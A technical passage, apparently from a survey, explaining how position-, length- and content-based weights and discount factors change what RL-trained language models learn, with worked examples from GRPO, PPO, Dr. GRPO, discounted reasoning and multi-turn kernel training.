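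If every prefix had its own parameters, the parameters for $s$ would receive only this term, and a positive $w(s)$ would change the size of their update but not its direction. The weighted update would be zero exactly where the unweighted one is, so the weights would keep the unweighted optimum as a resting point and add no new ones.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't disturb this argument. The probabilities of all actions at a prefix add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and any number that depends only on the prefix drops out of the average. He and colleagues prove this for unweighted updates, and it remains true after multiplication by $w(s)$. (Potential-based shaping acts as a baseline of this kind.)

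If the advantage already includes the KL penalty, as in standard PPO, the weight multiplies both the reward and the penalty, so their balance stays the same. GRPO keeps the penalty as a separate term, so a weight of 2 on the advantage has the same local effect on that balance as halving the penalty coefficient β at that token.

A language model uses the same parameters at every prefix, so one change to them alters its behaviour at many prefixes, and the weights determine how much each prefix counts in the update. Suppose a model can learn to check its work at both step 1 and step 3, or at neither. Checking at step 1 raises the return by 0.3, and checking at step 3 lowers it by 0.2. The unweighted update adds these effects to get +0.1, so the model learns to check. With update weights of 0.5 and 1.5, the sum is 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15, so the model learns not to check. Training then ends at the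 worse policy, even though every weight is positive and depends only on position.

A model that could learn to check at step 1 and not at step 3 would avoid this conflict. The prefix contains the information needed to tell the two steps apart, so avoiding the conflict depends on how well the model can use it. The effect of update weights therefore depends on the model, whereas the effect of reward weights on the optimum follows from the rewards alone.

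### Dividing by response length

The argument also fails if the weight depends on the finished response. The best-known example is GRPO's standard loss, which averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group. Every token in response $i$ therefore gets the advantage $\hat A_i/|y_i|$, where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in an answer of 100 tokens and −0.001 in an answer of 1,000.

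The model chooses each token before the response's length is fixed, so the factor $1/|y_i|$ can't be moved outside the average over continuations and acts like part of the return. Suppose the model has made a fatal mistake and can either stop at 100 tokens or ramble to 1,000. The unweighted objective gives both the same value, because both answers are wrong. With a reward of −1 for a wrong answer, the penalty per token is −0.01 for stopping and −0.001 for rambling. If the model does each half the time, the average is −0.0055. Stopping is 0.0045 worse than this average and rambling is 0.0045 better, so training makes rambling more probable.

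Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and its opposite effect on correct answers, where the shorter answer is reinforced more per token. They argue that the division may account for some of the growth in response length during training, which researchers had often read as a sign of better reasoning. They found the same division in all the popular open-source PPO implementations they examined, although the PPO formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and dividing by length is harmless.

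Their correction, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and the division by the group's standard deviation. The standard deviation is the same for all responses in a group, so dividing by it works almost like a weight on the prompt. It is 0.33 when one answer out of eight is correct and 0.5 when half are, so the division multiplies differences in reward by 3 in the first case and by 2 in the second. This changes how much each question influences the shared parameters, but not which response to a question counts as better.

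In their experiments, Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer while maintaining reasoning performance. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 43.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition in 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. That score reflects the whole training recipe, including the prompt template and training questions, so it doesn't measure the effect of the correction alone.

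Later work mostly supports the claim about length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares averaging within each response with the rule in DAPO, a variant of GRPO that weights every token equally by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group. With averaging within each response, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's wrong answers tended to be much longer than its correct ones. Wang and colleagues list seven other methods that omit length normalisation.

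The effect on accuracy seems smaller. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared models trained on only correct samples with models trained on only incorrect ones. Length bias might distort this comparison, because it favours short responses among correct samples and long ones among incorrect samples. However, the performance trends were the same when the experiments were repeated with the unbiased variant.

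The division should have little effect on a question that the model can master. If the model answers correctly every time, all the advantages are zero, and dividing them leaves them at zero. An always-correct policy therefore remains a stationary point, whatever the length of its answers. The bias affects training on questions that the model still sometimes gets wrong.

### The missing $\gamma^t$

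Much of the reinforcement-learning code in common use contains another weight that its formulas don't mention. With a discount factor below 1, the exact gradient of the discounted objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\,Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

as He and colleagues derive for text. The discount appears twice. Inside $Q_\gamma$ it reduces later rewards relative to the current step, and outside it reduces the update itself at later steps. Most code keeps the inner discount and drops the outer one. Compared with the exact gradient, this multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^{-(t-1)}$, a weight that rises with position. For γ = 0.99, it reaches about 20 at token 300.

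Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that for any γ below 1 the resulting update is not, in general, the gradient of any objective. Their example has two states with one parameter each. In the first state, one action leads on to the second, where one action earns a reward of 1. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the probabilities of these two actions. The discounted objective is $\gamma p_1p_2$, but the usual update has the components

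$$\big(\gamma\,p_1'\,p_2,\;\; p_1\,p_2'\big),$$

where a prime marks the derivative with respect to that action's own parameter. If this were the gradient of some function, differentiating the first component by the second parameter would give the same result as differentiating the second component by the first parameter. The results are $\gamma p_1'p_2'$ and $p_1'p_2'$, which are equal only if γ = 1.

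The lack of an objective does no harm in this example. For any γ above 0, both the exact gradient and the usual update always raise both probabilities, so training approaches the same policy either way. The states have separate parameters, so the missing factor only changes how fast each state's parameters move.

In a second example from Nota and Thomas, one shared parameter sets the probability $p$ of choosing the first of two actions in every state, and γ is 0, so each step gets credit only for its immediate reward. At step 1 the first action earns 2 more than the second. At step 2 it earns 4 less immediately, but over the rest of the episode it leads to a total of 98 instead of −98. The exact gradient counts only step 1, so it raises $p$. The usual update also counts step 2 at full weight, which gives $2p(1-p) - 4p(1-p)$, and this is always negative. Training drives $p$ to zero, where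 the discounted return is −1 and the undiscounted return is −99, the lowest possible values of both.

Nota and Thomas also reviewed eight papers behind a popular library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and only one acknowledged leaving out the factor. But restoring it would make the model learn very little from the end of a long response, so it isn't clearly an improvement. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the undiscounted gradient, on the grounds that the discounted objective rarely reflects what practitioners want. Most language-model training avoids the problem by setting γ = 1.

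In *Every Step Counts*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a discount when training models to write database queries over several turns. The model can run a query, read the result and try again. The outcome reward $R$ is 1 for the correct format plus 2 for a correct result, and turn $t$ of a response that ends at turn $T$ gets the credit $\gamma^{T-t}R$, with $\gamma = 0.98$. Because $T$ depends on what the model does after turn $t$, the discount factor is part of the return, not a positional weight on the update. It therefore changes the objective by making it more rewarding to finish sooner.

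Their normalisation makes the change larger than 0.98 suggests. They subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation over all the turns in a group. Suppose that a group contains two correct responses, one with three turns and one with six. GRPO would give both an advantage of zero. Under the discounted credit, the outcome part of the advantage comes out like this:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
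|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-turn response | −0.02 | 0.61 | 1.24 | | | |
| Six-turn response | −1.81 | −1.23 | −0.63 | −0.02 | 0.61 | 1.24 |

The opening of the longer response gets a strong penalty even though its answer is correct, because dividing the small differences in credit by an equally small standard deviation enlarges them. An always-correct policy that could finish in fewer turns is not a stationary point, although it is one under GRPO's division by length.

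A designer may want that if the system pays for every query, and Dai and colleagues do report fewer turns. Their models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters also beat GRPO by an average of 3.25, 2.00 and 1.60 percentage points, respectively. These gains come from the whole method, which includes separate process rewards for each query, though removing the discount did lower performance in their ablation.

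### GAE's λ as a positional weight

PPO usually combines the critic's prediction errors by generalised advantage estimation (GAE). If $V$ is the critic's prediction, the error at step $k$ is

$$\delta_k=r_k-\big(V(s_k)-\gamma V(s_{k+1})\big),$$

and the advantage at step $t$ is a weighted sum of the errors from that step onward:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k\ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k .$$

Here λ is a number from 0 to 1. Each error therefore contributes to the update for the action $l$ steps earlier with weight $(\gamma\lambda)^l$.

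In PPO, these weights need not change what the model learns. If the critic's predictions are exactly right, each later error averages zero given the current prefix and action, so λ affects the noise in the update but not its expected value. A real critic makes mistakes, and λ then determines how much the update relies on the critic's predictions rather than on the rewards that follow.

*GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) applies the backward form to GRPO, which has no critic, and replaces every $\delta_t$ with the response's group advantage. This advantage is the same at every token and doesn't average to zero, so λ becomes a real positional weight.

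They test two ways of applying it, one giving more weight to early tokens and the other to late ones. In the "trace" version, the advantage at each token also updates the tokens before it, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ per token of distance. Each token's total weight is the sum of these weights over itself and all later tokens, so with λ = 0.99 and no clipping, it is almost 100 near the start of a long response and 1 at the last token. In the "weight" version, the loss of the token at position $t$ (counting from zero) is multiplied by $1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^t$, which rises from 1 at the first token towards 100 for the same λ. These weights depend only on position, so they meet the condition for separate parameters, whereas the trace version's weights depend on how many tokens are still to come.

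Parthasarathi and colleagues also try a schedule called "both", which emphasises the earliest tokens as much as the most recent ones. They reason that GRPO's group mean is a better baseline near the start of a response, and that returns are less variable near the end. In training runs on two 1.5-billion-parameter models, "both" consistently beat GRPO and sometimes beat the decaying schedule, called "recent". Of the two values they tried for λ, 0.99 worked better than 0.98.

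GRPO-λ achieved higher average accuracy than GRPO across five mathematics benchmarks. The gains were 1.2 and 2.8 percentage points for the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, 5.8 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, and 2.2 points (from 42.9% to 45.1%) for a 7-billion-parameter model.

These gains are hard to attribute to any particular emphasis on position. The trace and weight versions emphasise opposite ends of the response, yet their average performance was similar. Both also make updates much larger overall, because the weights don't average 1. Parthasarathi and colleagues limit negative advantages to −0.1 to keep GRPO-λ stable, so the weaker penalty for wrong answers may also contribute to the gains over GRPO. They report that training is less stable than with GRPO and moves the model further from the reference model.

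### Weights chosen by content

Other methods choose the weight by what a token or turn does. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, study models that pick the right tool for a Spanish request but fill in its arguments in English. They multiply the reward by 1.5 or 3 for tokens inside argument values and leave it unchanged elsewhere. The results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with weights of 1 and 3 are:

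| | Arguments in the right language | Whole call correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, weight 1 | 74.0% | 55.3% |
| GRPO, weight 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% |
| PPO, weight 1 | 71.1% | 45.4% |
| PPO, weight 3 | 50.8% | 25.9% |

Chauhan and colleagues attribute PPO's collapse to its normalisation of advantages across the batch. Their formula applies the weight to the reward before any baseline is subtracted, which could do damage. Suppose that every response earns a reward of 1 and a quarter of the tokens are argument values. If those tokens have a weight of 3 and the rest have a weight of 1, the mean over all tokens is 1.5. Subtracting the mean gives argument tokens +1.5 and all other tokens −0.5, so training would penalise most of a good response. Multiplying the advantage by the weight after normalisation would avoid this.

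The gain with GRPO is modest. In another comparison in the same paper, a GRPO run with the same reward design reached 81.2% and 66.9%, so results vary between runs by more than the 3.7 points gained from the weight. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 79.1% and 67.4%.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose which turns get extra weight. A search agent periodically summarises its work and cites the turns that mattered, and in successful runs those turns get a larger advantage. A weight that depends on success can reinforce a useless habit. Suppose a cited turn has no influence on the outcome, half the runs succeed, and the advantages are +1 and −1. With a weight of 1.5 after success and 1 after failure, the turn's weighted advantage averages +0.25 instead of 0. Yin and colleagues reduce this risk by removing the extra weight when failed runs cite a similar turn.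 On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of multi-step search, their method beat the strongest competing method by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model.

DepGPO, a method for agents that work in a computer terminal (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *Credit Where It Matters*), derives its weights from the record of which commands read and wrote which files. It starts from the files and other resources that the automatic grader inspects and traces backwards. A command that writes a file gets credit for the share of its lines that end up in those resources or feed into something that does. A command that only reads gets credit for the later writes it supports. For each turn, DepGPO adds up the credits, subtracts the lowest total in the run and rescales the results so that the average over tokens is 1. It then multiplies the ordinary GRPO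 advantage by these weights. If three turns have credits of 0, 0.5 and 1 and lengths of 100, 100 and 200 tokens, their weights are 0, 0.8 and 1.6.

The weights are never negative, so a successful run never gets a penalty. But they depend on the finished run, because a later command can overwrite a file and remove the credit for writing it. The guarantee for separate parameters therefore doesn't apply, although a policy that always succeeds is still a stationary point.

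Li and colleagues compared DepGPO with GRPO from the same starting model, on the same tasks and with the same optimisation settings. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks, the success rates with one of their two training sets were:

| | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | DepGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3% | 11.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25.9% | 25.1% | 37.8% |

GRPO left both models slightly or clearly worse than before training. In the 9-billion-parameter run, its training reward rose at first and later fell, while DepGPO's stayed higher, so part of DepGPO's advantage is that it avoided this decline. The choice of turns also seems to matter. When Li and colleagues gave every writing command full credit, whether or not the grader used its output, the smaller model's success rate fell from 25.2% to 18.7%. They did not test the same weights assigned to random turns,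 which would have separated the benefit of choosing the right turns from the effect of uneven weights.

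## Discounting the final reward by response length

Many language models train on a single outcome reward for the finished response. A discount factor then has only one reward to multiply. Taking each token as a step, a correct answer that earns 1 after $K$ tokens is worth $\gamma^K$. (Some formulas have $K-1$ in the exponent, which changes no comparison.) A discount factor below 1 therefore puts a price on length, and because responses are long, the price can be steep:

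| Length of correct answer | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 0.049 | 0.741 | 0.970 |
| 600 tokens | 0.002 | 0.549 | 0.942 |
| 3,000 tokens | below 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.741 |

### Where the optimum switches

Suppose one policy answers 80% of questions correctly in 300 tokens, and another answers 90% correctly in 600. Their discounted values are $0.8\gamma^{300}$ and $0.9\gamma^{600}$, which are equal when

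$$\gamma = \left(\frac{0.8}{0.9}\right)^{1/300} \approx 0.9996 .$$

At γ = 0.999, the less accurate policy has a value of 0.593 and the more accurate one 0.494, so the less accurate policy is optimal. At γ = 0.9999, the values are 0.776 and 0.848, and the more accurate policy is optimal. Rounding γ to three decimal places can therefore make it impossible to tell which policy the objective favors.

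$d$ extra tokens are worthwhile only if they multiply the success rate by more than $\gamma^{-d}$. Because only the ratio of the success rates matters, a gain of a given number of percentage points justifies more extra tokens on hard questions, where the success rate starts low. At γ = 0.999, raising success from 10% to 20% justifies about 690 extra tokens, while raising it from 90% to 95% justifies only 54.

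The discount doesn't change the value of wrong answers if they earn 0. If they earn −1, it gives the model an incentive to make them longer, as GRPO's division by length does. At γ = 0.999, the penalty for a wrong answer falls from 0.905 at 100 tokens to 0.368 at 1,000.

### What a discount factor near 1 guarantees

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this trade for discount factors close to 1. Let $p(\pi)$ be the probability that policy π answers correctly, $L(\pi)$ the mean length of its correct answers, $H$ the maximum length and $\varepsilon = 1-\gamma$. They show that the discounted objective is

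$$J_\gamma(\pi) = p(\pi)\big(1 - \varepsilon\,(L(\pi)-1)\big) + \text{remainder}, \qquad |\text{remainder}| \le \tfrac12 (H-1)(H-2)\,\varepsilon^2 .$$

The formula comes from approximating $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ by $1-n\varepsilon$ and averaging over the correct answers. At γ = 0.9999, it gives 0.776 and 0.846 for the two policies above, close to the exact values. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the error is at most 0.005 at γ = 0.9999, but at γ = 0.999 the bound is 0.5, which is too large to be useful.

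In the formula, length is multiplied by ε, so as γ approaches 1, any fixed difference in success probability eventually outweighs the difference in length. Length then matters only when comparing policies that succeed equally often. Ayoub and colleagues formalize this using Blackwell optimality, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor between some threshold and 1. They prove that every such policy has the highest possible success probability and, among policies with that probability, the shortest correct answers on average.

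A third policy that answers 90% of questions correctly in 500 tokens shows both effects. It ties with the 600-token policy at γ = 1 and beats it at every γ between 0 and 1. It also beats the 300-token policy when γ is above about 0.9994, so it is the Blackwell-optimal policy of the three.

The threshold exists because the difference between two policies' discounted values is a polynomial in γ. Unless this polynomial is zero everywhere, it changes sign only finitely many times, so with finitely many policies the ranking stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) similarly describes the classical result as splitting the range of discount factors into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. The guarantee covers only the last segment, next to 1.

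### How close to 1 is close enough

The theorem assumes a reward of exactly 0 or 1, given once at the end. Ayoub and colleagues also assume a finite set of policies to guarantee that a threshold exists. A language model in training doesn't meet this second assumption because its probabilities vary continuously.

Discounting the final reward by length can lower the accuracy of the optimal policy, however close γ is to 1. Suppose that a setting $x$ between 0 and 1 gives the model a success probability of $1-x^2$ and a mean length of $600-100x$ tokens. Raising $x$ slightly above 0 shortens responses in proportion to $x$ but reduces success only in proportion to $x^2$. For every γ below 1, some positive $x$ therefore gives a higher discounted reward than $x=0$, where accuracy is highest. The loss of accuracy can be negligible. At γ = 0.9999, the best $x$ is about 0.005, and success falls by 0.0025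 percentage points.

For a given maximum length, Ayoub and colleagues recover a finite set of policies by considering only greedy ones, which always choose the most probable token. But the theorem ranks greedy policies by their own discounted value, while training improves the value of sampled responses. The theorem therefore identifies the best policy to deploy but doesn't guarantee that training leads to it.

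They also derive an explicit bound on the threshold, but it is far too conservative to use. For a problem with only three states, deterministic transitions and rewards of 0 or 1, their formula requires γ to be within about $4\times10^{-17}$ of 1. Text has a state for every possible prefix, so a designer has to find a suitable γ by experiment.

How close γ must be to 1 also depends on the problems. Suppose that 2,000 extra tokens raise success on a hard problem from 50% to 51%. The longer approach is optimal only if γ is above about 0.99999, so a γ of 0.9999 makes the shorter, less accurate approach optimal. For a finite set of problems, Ayoub and colleagues take the highest such threshold of any problem in the set. Adding one harder problem can raise it, so a γ that is high enough for school arithmetic may be too low for competition mathematics.

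### A discount compared with a cost per token

Without a discount, an outcome reward does not penalize a model for continuing to reason after its answer is certain. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) models reasoning as a series of attempts, each of which succeeds with a fixed probability $q$, and the answer is correct once $n$ attempts have succeeded. The paper's theorem states the stronger result that no policy with a finite expected length is optimal in this model when the reward does not depend on length.

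This seems to be wrong in their own model, which lets the policy act on everything that has happened so far. A policy that keeps trying until it has $n$ successes and then stops is always correct, and it needs $n/q$ attempts on average, which is finite. A weaker claim does hold in the model. Idling for any finite time after the last success doesn't lower the reward, so the short policy and many longer ones are equally optimal unless a discount breaks the tie.

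Zhai and colleagues also measured how much of its reasoning a model could omit. They took 1,880 correct chains of reasoning from four models on two mathematics benchmarks, cut each one off after every step, and made the model answer immediately. Depending on the model and benchmark, an average of 61% to 93% of the steps came after the first point where the forced answer was correct. Responses could therefore possibly be much shorter with little loss of accuracy. The figures probably overstate how much shorter, because an early correct answer can be a lucky guess, and the model may be unable to detect that it could stop there.

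A penalty per token can also break the tie. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small penalty per step as equivalent to discounting in this setting, but the equivalence is only approximate, and there are two kinds of penalty.

Some rewards penalize length only in correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common one that gives $1-cK$ for a correct answer of $K$ tokens and 0 for a wrong one. With $c = 1-\gamma$, $1-cK$ is the first-order approximation to $\gamma^K$. For $c = 0.0001$, the linear and discounted rewards are 0.940 and 0.942 at 600 tokens, but −0.50 and 0.22 at 15,000. A correct answer of 15,000 tokens therefore earns less than a wrong one under the linear penalty. This can't happen with $\gamma^K$, which is always positive.

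The other kind of length penalty applies to every response, as in the objective $\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[K]$ that Zhai and colleagues recommend. Because it also penalizes long wrong answers, it encourages the model to abandon hopeless questions quickly. With λ = 0.001, this objective is close to a discount of 0.999 on questions the model usually answers correctly. Raising success from 90% to 95% justifies 50 extra tokens under the penalty and almost the same number under the discount. The two differ greatly on questions the model usually gets wrong, where raising success from 10% to 20% justifies only 100 extra tokens under the penalty but about 690 under the discount.

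As λ approaches zero, this objective also maximises success first and then minimises length, but it counts the length of all responses instead of only the correct ones. A larger length penalty can lower accuracy. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty to the correctness reward often lowers accuracy, and attributes this partly to a mismatch between the penalty and the question's difficulty.

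### A recipe for discounted training

Ayoub and colleagues use the return

$$R(x,y) = \gamma^{K(y)}\, r_{\rm correct}(x,y) + r_{\rm format}(x,y),$$

where $K(y)$ counts only the tokens between tags that mark the model's reasoning. The final answer and formatting tokens are free. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell by about 0.5% to 1.0%. The model sometimes dropped formatting tags that the grader needed, or shortened the answer itself, for example by leaving zeros off long integers.

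The formatting reward also stays undiscounted, although popular training libraries such as ByteDance's verl discount both rewards. A model can earn the formatting reward with a wrong answer, so discounting it would encourage short responses to questions the model is likely to get wrong.

They choose γ by bisection to find the value furthest from 1 that still preserves training accuracy. The test uses plain accuracy because the discounted return would favour short answers by definition. They first tune the other settings for the undiscounted method and then keep them fixed. Where necessary, they generate more responses for the discounted method, whose responses are shorter, so that both methods train on a similar number of tokens.

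Discounting the final reward by response length gives every token in a response the same factor $\gamma^K$, which agrees with the exact gradient of the discounted objective. The usual PPO code drops the factor $\gamma^{t-1}$ from the update, so it gives early tokens much less credit than late ones.

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which enlarges even tiny differences in discounted reward between correct answers. Moving γ closer to 1 therefore hardly reduces the discount's pressure for short answers on questions that the model always gets right, though it does reduce that pressure in groups that also contain wrong answers.

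The KL penalty also limits how strongly discounting favours short answers. If a fixed reference model gives two correct answers of 300 and 600 tokens equal probability, then with γ = 0.9999 and β = 0.1 the optimal policy writes the shorter one only 1.33 times as often. It therefore doesn't minimise length, although the Blackwell result would suggest that it should. Ayoub and colleagues periodically replace the reference model with the current policy to prevent a sudden collapse into very short answers. This also lets the preference for shorter answers build up, and if each stage reached its optimum, ten stages would make the shorter answer about 18 times as frequent as the longer one.

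### Accuracy and length in the experiments

Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with GRPO, with and without discounting. They trained and tested Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct and Llama 3 8B-Instruct on GSM8K and MATH, with three training seeds and ten evaluation seeds per model. They trained Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B-Instruct on part of the DeepScaleR mathematics collection and tested them on four other datasets, with five evaluation seeds. Accuracy below is the share of first answers that were correct.

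| Model | Test | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discount | Tokens, no discount | Tokens, discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00% | 61.00% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
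| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.46% | 29.85% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OlympiadBench | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.00% | 59.50% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.00% | 10.67% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.21% | 27.43% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OlympiadBench | 35.13% | 34.76% | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter in all twelve comparisons, and accuracy stayed the same or rose in all but three. It fell by 0.25 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B on MATH, by 1.24 points for Phi-4 on OlympiadBench, and by 0.37 points for Qwen2.5 14B on OlympiadBench.

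The OlympiadBench losses could be explained by some of its problems having a higher threshold than the training questions. They could also be noise, since accuracy rose on AIME, which is also hard. The larger gains could be noise too. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain of 5.33 points is fewer than two problems. Evaluation used greedy decoding, so repeating it with other seeds is little help in estimating how much the results would vary between training runs.

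The selection rule also helped the discounted runs match the undiscounted run's accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues reported the discounted run with the shortest responses among those whose training accuracy was at least as high as the undiscounted run's. The table therefore shows that some γ worked for these models, not that every γ near 1 would have. In a separate sweep with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, smaller values of γ consistently shortened responses but could also reduce accuracy.

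### Separate discount factors for separate rewards

A model can receive several rewards that need different treatment. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with a correctness reward at the end of the response and a penalty on each repeated token. They gave each reward $m$ its own discount factor in PPO's advantage:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}\sum_m \gamma_m^{\,l}\, r_{m,t+l} - V(s_t).$$

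A low discount factor worked better for the repetition penalty and a high one for the correctness reward. With a low factor, the penalty mainly affects the tokens just before the repetition, which are most likely to have caused it.

This works because PPO leaves out the factor $\gamma^{t-1}$. If the update included it, a repetition at token 1,000 would have a weight of about 0.00004 with γ = 0.99, and the model could repeat itself late in a response with almost no penalty. The low discount factor is therefore better understood as a way to direct the update than as a sign that late repetition doesn't matter.

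When Yeo and colleagues lowered the discount factor for the correctness reward, the model abandoned approaches that didn't quickly lead to an answer, and accuracy fell. They suggest that only the tokens shortly before the correct answer received much credit, so the model undervalued useful intermediate steps. The discounted objective also favours short responses, so part of the change may come from a different optimal policy. Ayoub and colleagues avoid the uneven credit by applying the same discount to every token in a response.

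Yeo and colleagues' correctness reward already depended on length. Short correct answers earned more than long ones, and long wrong answers were penalized less than short ones to encourage more thinking on hard questions. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself, and they used the repetition penalty to counter this. A discount creates the same incentive to lengthen wrong answers when those answers have negative rewards.

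### Why most training uses γ = 1

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) justifies setting γ = 1 on the grounds that a response always ends, so its return stays finite without the discount that an infinite process needs. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) adds that γ = 1 avoids penalising long responses. The main experiments in *TPPO* (2026) also use γ = 1.

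According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, several implementations leave the final reward undiscounted but use a γ slightly below 1 in generalised advantage estimation to reduce noise on long responses. If the critic predicts the undiscounted chance of success, this lowers each of its prediction errors by $1-\gamma$ times its prediction for the next prefix. The reduction applies at every token after which the response continues, so the setting discourages length.

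Length still affects the reward when γ = 1, because an answer left unfinished at the token limit gets no credit. When Yeo and colleagues used a plain reward of 1 for correct answers, responses grew until they reached the 16,000-token limit, and accuracy declined.

In June 2026 Yang and colleagues described discounting as a largely unexplored way to control length. Other tests from 2026 discounted by turn and reached different conclusions about the best discount factor. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a factor of 0.95 lowered task completion by about 3 to 13 percentage points compared with a factor of 1, while *Learning to Explore* (2026) chose 0.9 because agents explored too much at values near 1.

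*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sets the length reward separately for each question instead of using a single γ for all of them. It compares the accuracy of shorter and longer reasoning on each question, then adds a length bonus if longer reasoning is more accurate, a length penalty if shorter reasoning is more accurate, and neither if they tie. The bonus or penalty is the response's length divided by the maximum length, so a correct answer never scores below a wrong one. But on questions where shorter reasoning did better, the model can still increase its expected reward by giving shorter but somewhat less accurate responses.

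## Weighting the rewards of successive turns

A model that works in turns can try something, see the result and try again. For example, a coding model writes a program, reads the error message and writes a second version, and a grader can score both. The designer must decide how much each attempt should count, which depends on how people will use the system. Weights that work well when the system gets eight attempts can make it perform badly when it gets only one.

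### Which attempt counts

Suppose policy A scores 1 on each of three turns. Policy B tries a more ambitious design that fails twice before it works, and scores 0, 0 and 4. Which policy is better depends on what users need:

| What matters to users | A | B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the first attempt | 1 | 0 | A |
| Score of the last attempt | 1 | 4 | B |
| Score of the best attempt | 1 | 4 | B |
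| Sum of all scores | 3 | 4 | B |
| Turns needed to score at least 1 | 1 | 3 | A |

In a three-turn interaction, only the first turn's reward counts with weights of 1, 0 and 0, and only the last turn's reward counts with weights of 0, 0 and 1. Equal weights express the sum of all three rewards. No fixed weights can express the score of the best attempt, because the best attempt comes at different turns in different interactions, so the designer has to replace the sum with a maximum. If every turn takes time or money, the designer can subtract a penalty for each turn or use a discount factor.

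Under a discounted sum counted from turn one, A is worth $1+\gamma+\gamma^2$ and B is worth $4\gamma^2$. The two are equal when $3\gamma^2-\gamma-1=0$, which gives

$$\gamma=\frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6}\approx 0.77 .$$

A is optimal below this value and B above it. Under a discounted maximum, which keeps only the largest discounted score, A is worth 1 at every γ and B is still worth $4\gamma^2$, so B becomes optimal above γ = 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.77, A is optimal under the sum and B is optimal under the maximum. The sum counts A's score three times, even if A only submitted the same working program at each turn.

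### Sum against maximum in training

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, compared these two forms when they trained QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. Each turn is one attempt at a kernel. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speedup over a standard PyTorch implementation. Each turn is a separate training sample with its own return, counted afresh from that turn:

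$$R_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad R_t=\max_{i\ge t}\;\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i .$$

They had first tried two simpler rules. One scored each turn only on its own result, which gave early kernels no credit for the faster ones they led to. The other gave every turn the best score of the whole interaction, which ignored what each turn had contributed.

They then tested the sum and the maximum with γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8, letting each trained model revise its kernels over eight turns. The model trained with the sum and γ = 0.4 improved most over these turns, although its first attempts were worse. The model trained with the maximum and γ = 0.8 did better with fewer turns. They chose the sum with γ = 0.4 for the final model and trained it on four turns.

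They compared this model with one trained on single attempts, allowing each model 128 kernels per task. The table shows the average speedup of the fastest kernel, with the share of tasks solved in brackets.

| How the 128 attempts were arranged | Multi-turn training | Single-turn training |
|---|---|---|
| 128 runs of one turn | 0.65× (76%) | 0.70× (73%) |
| 32 runs of four turns | 1.02× (83%) | 0.81× (79%) |
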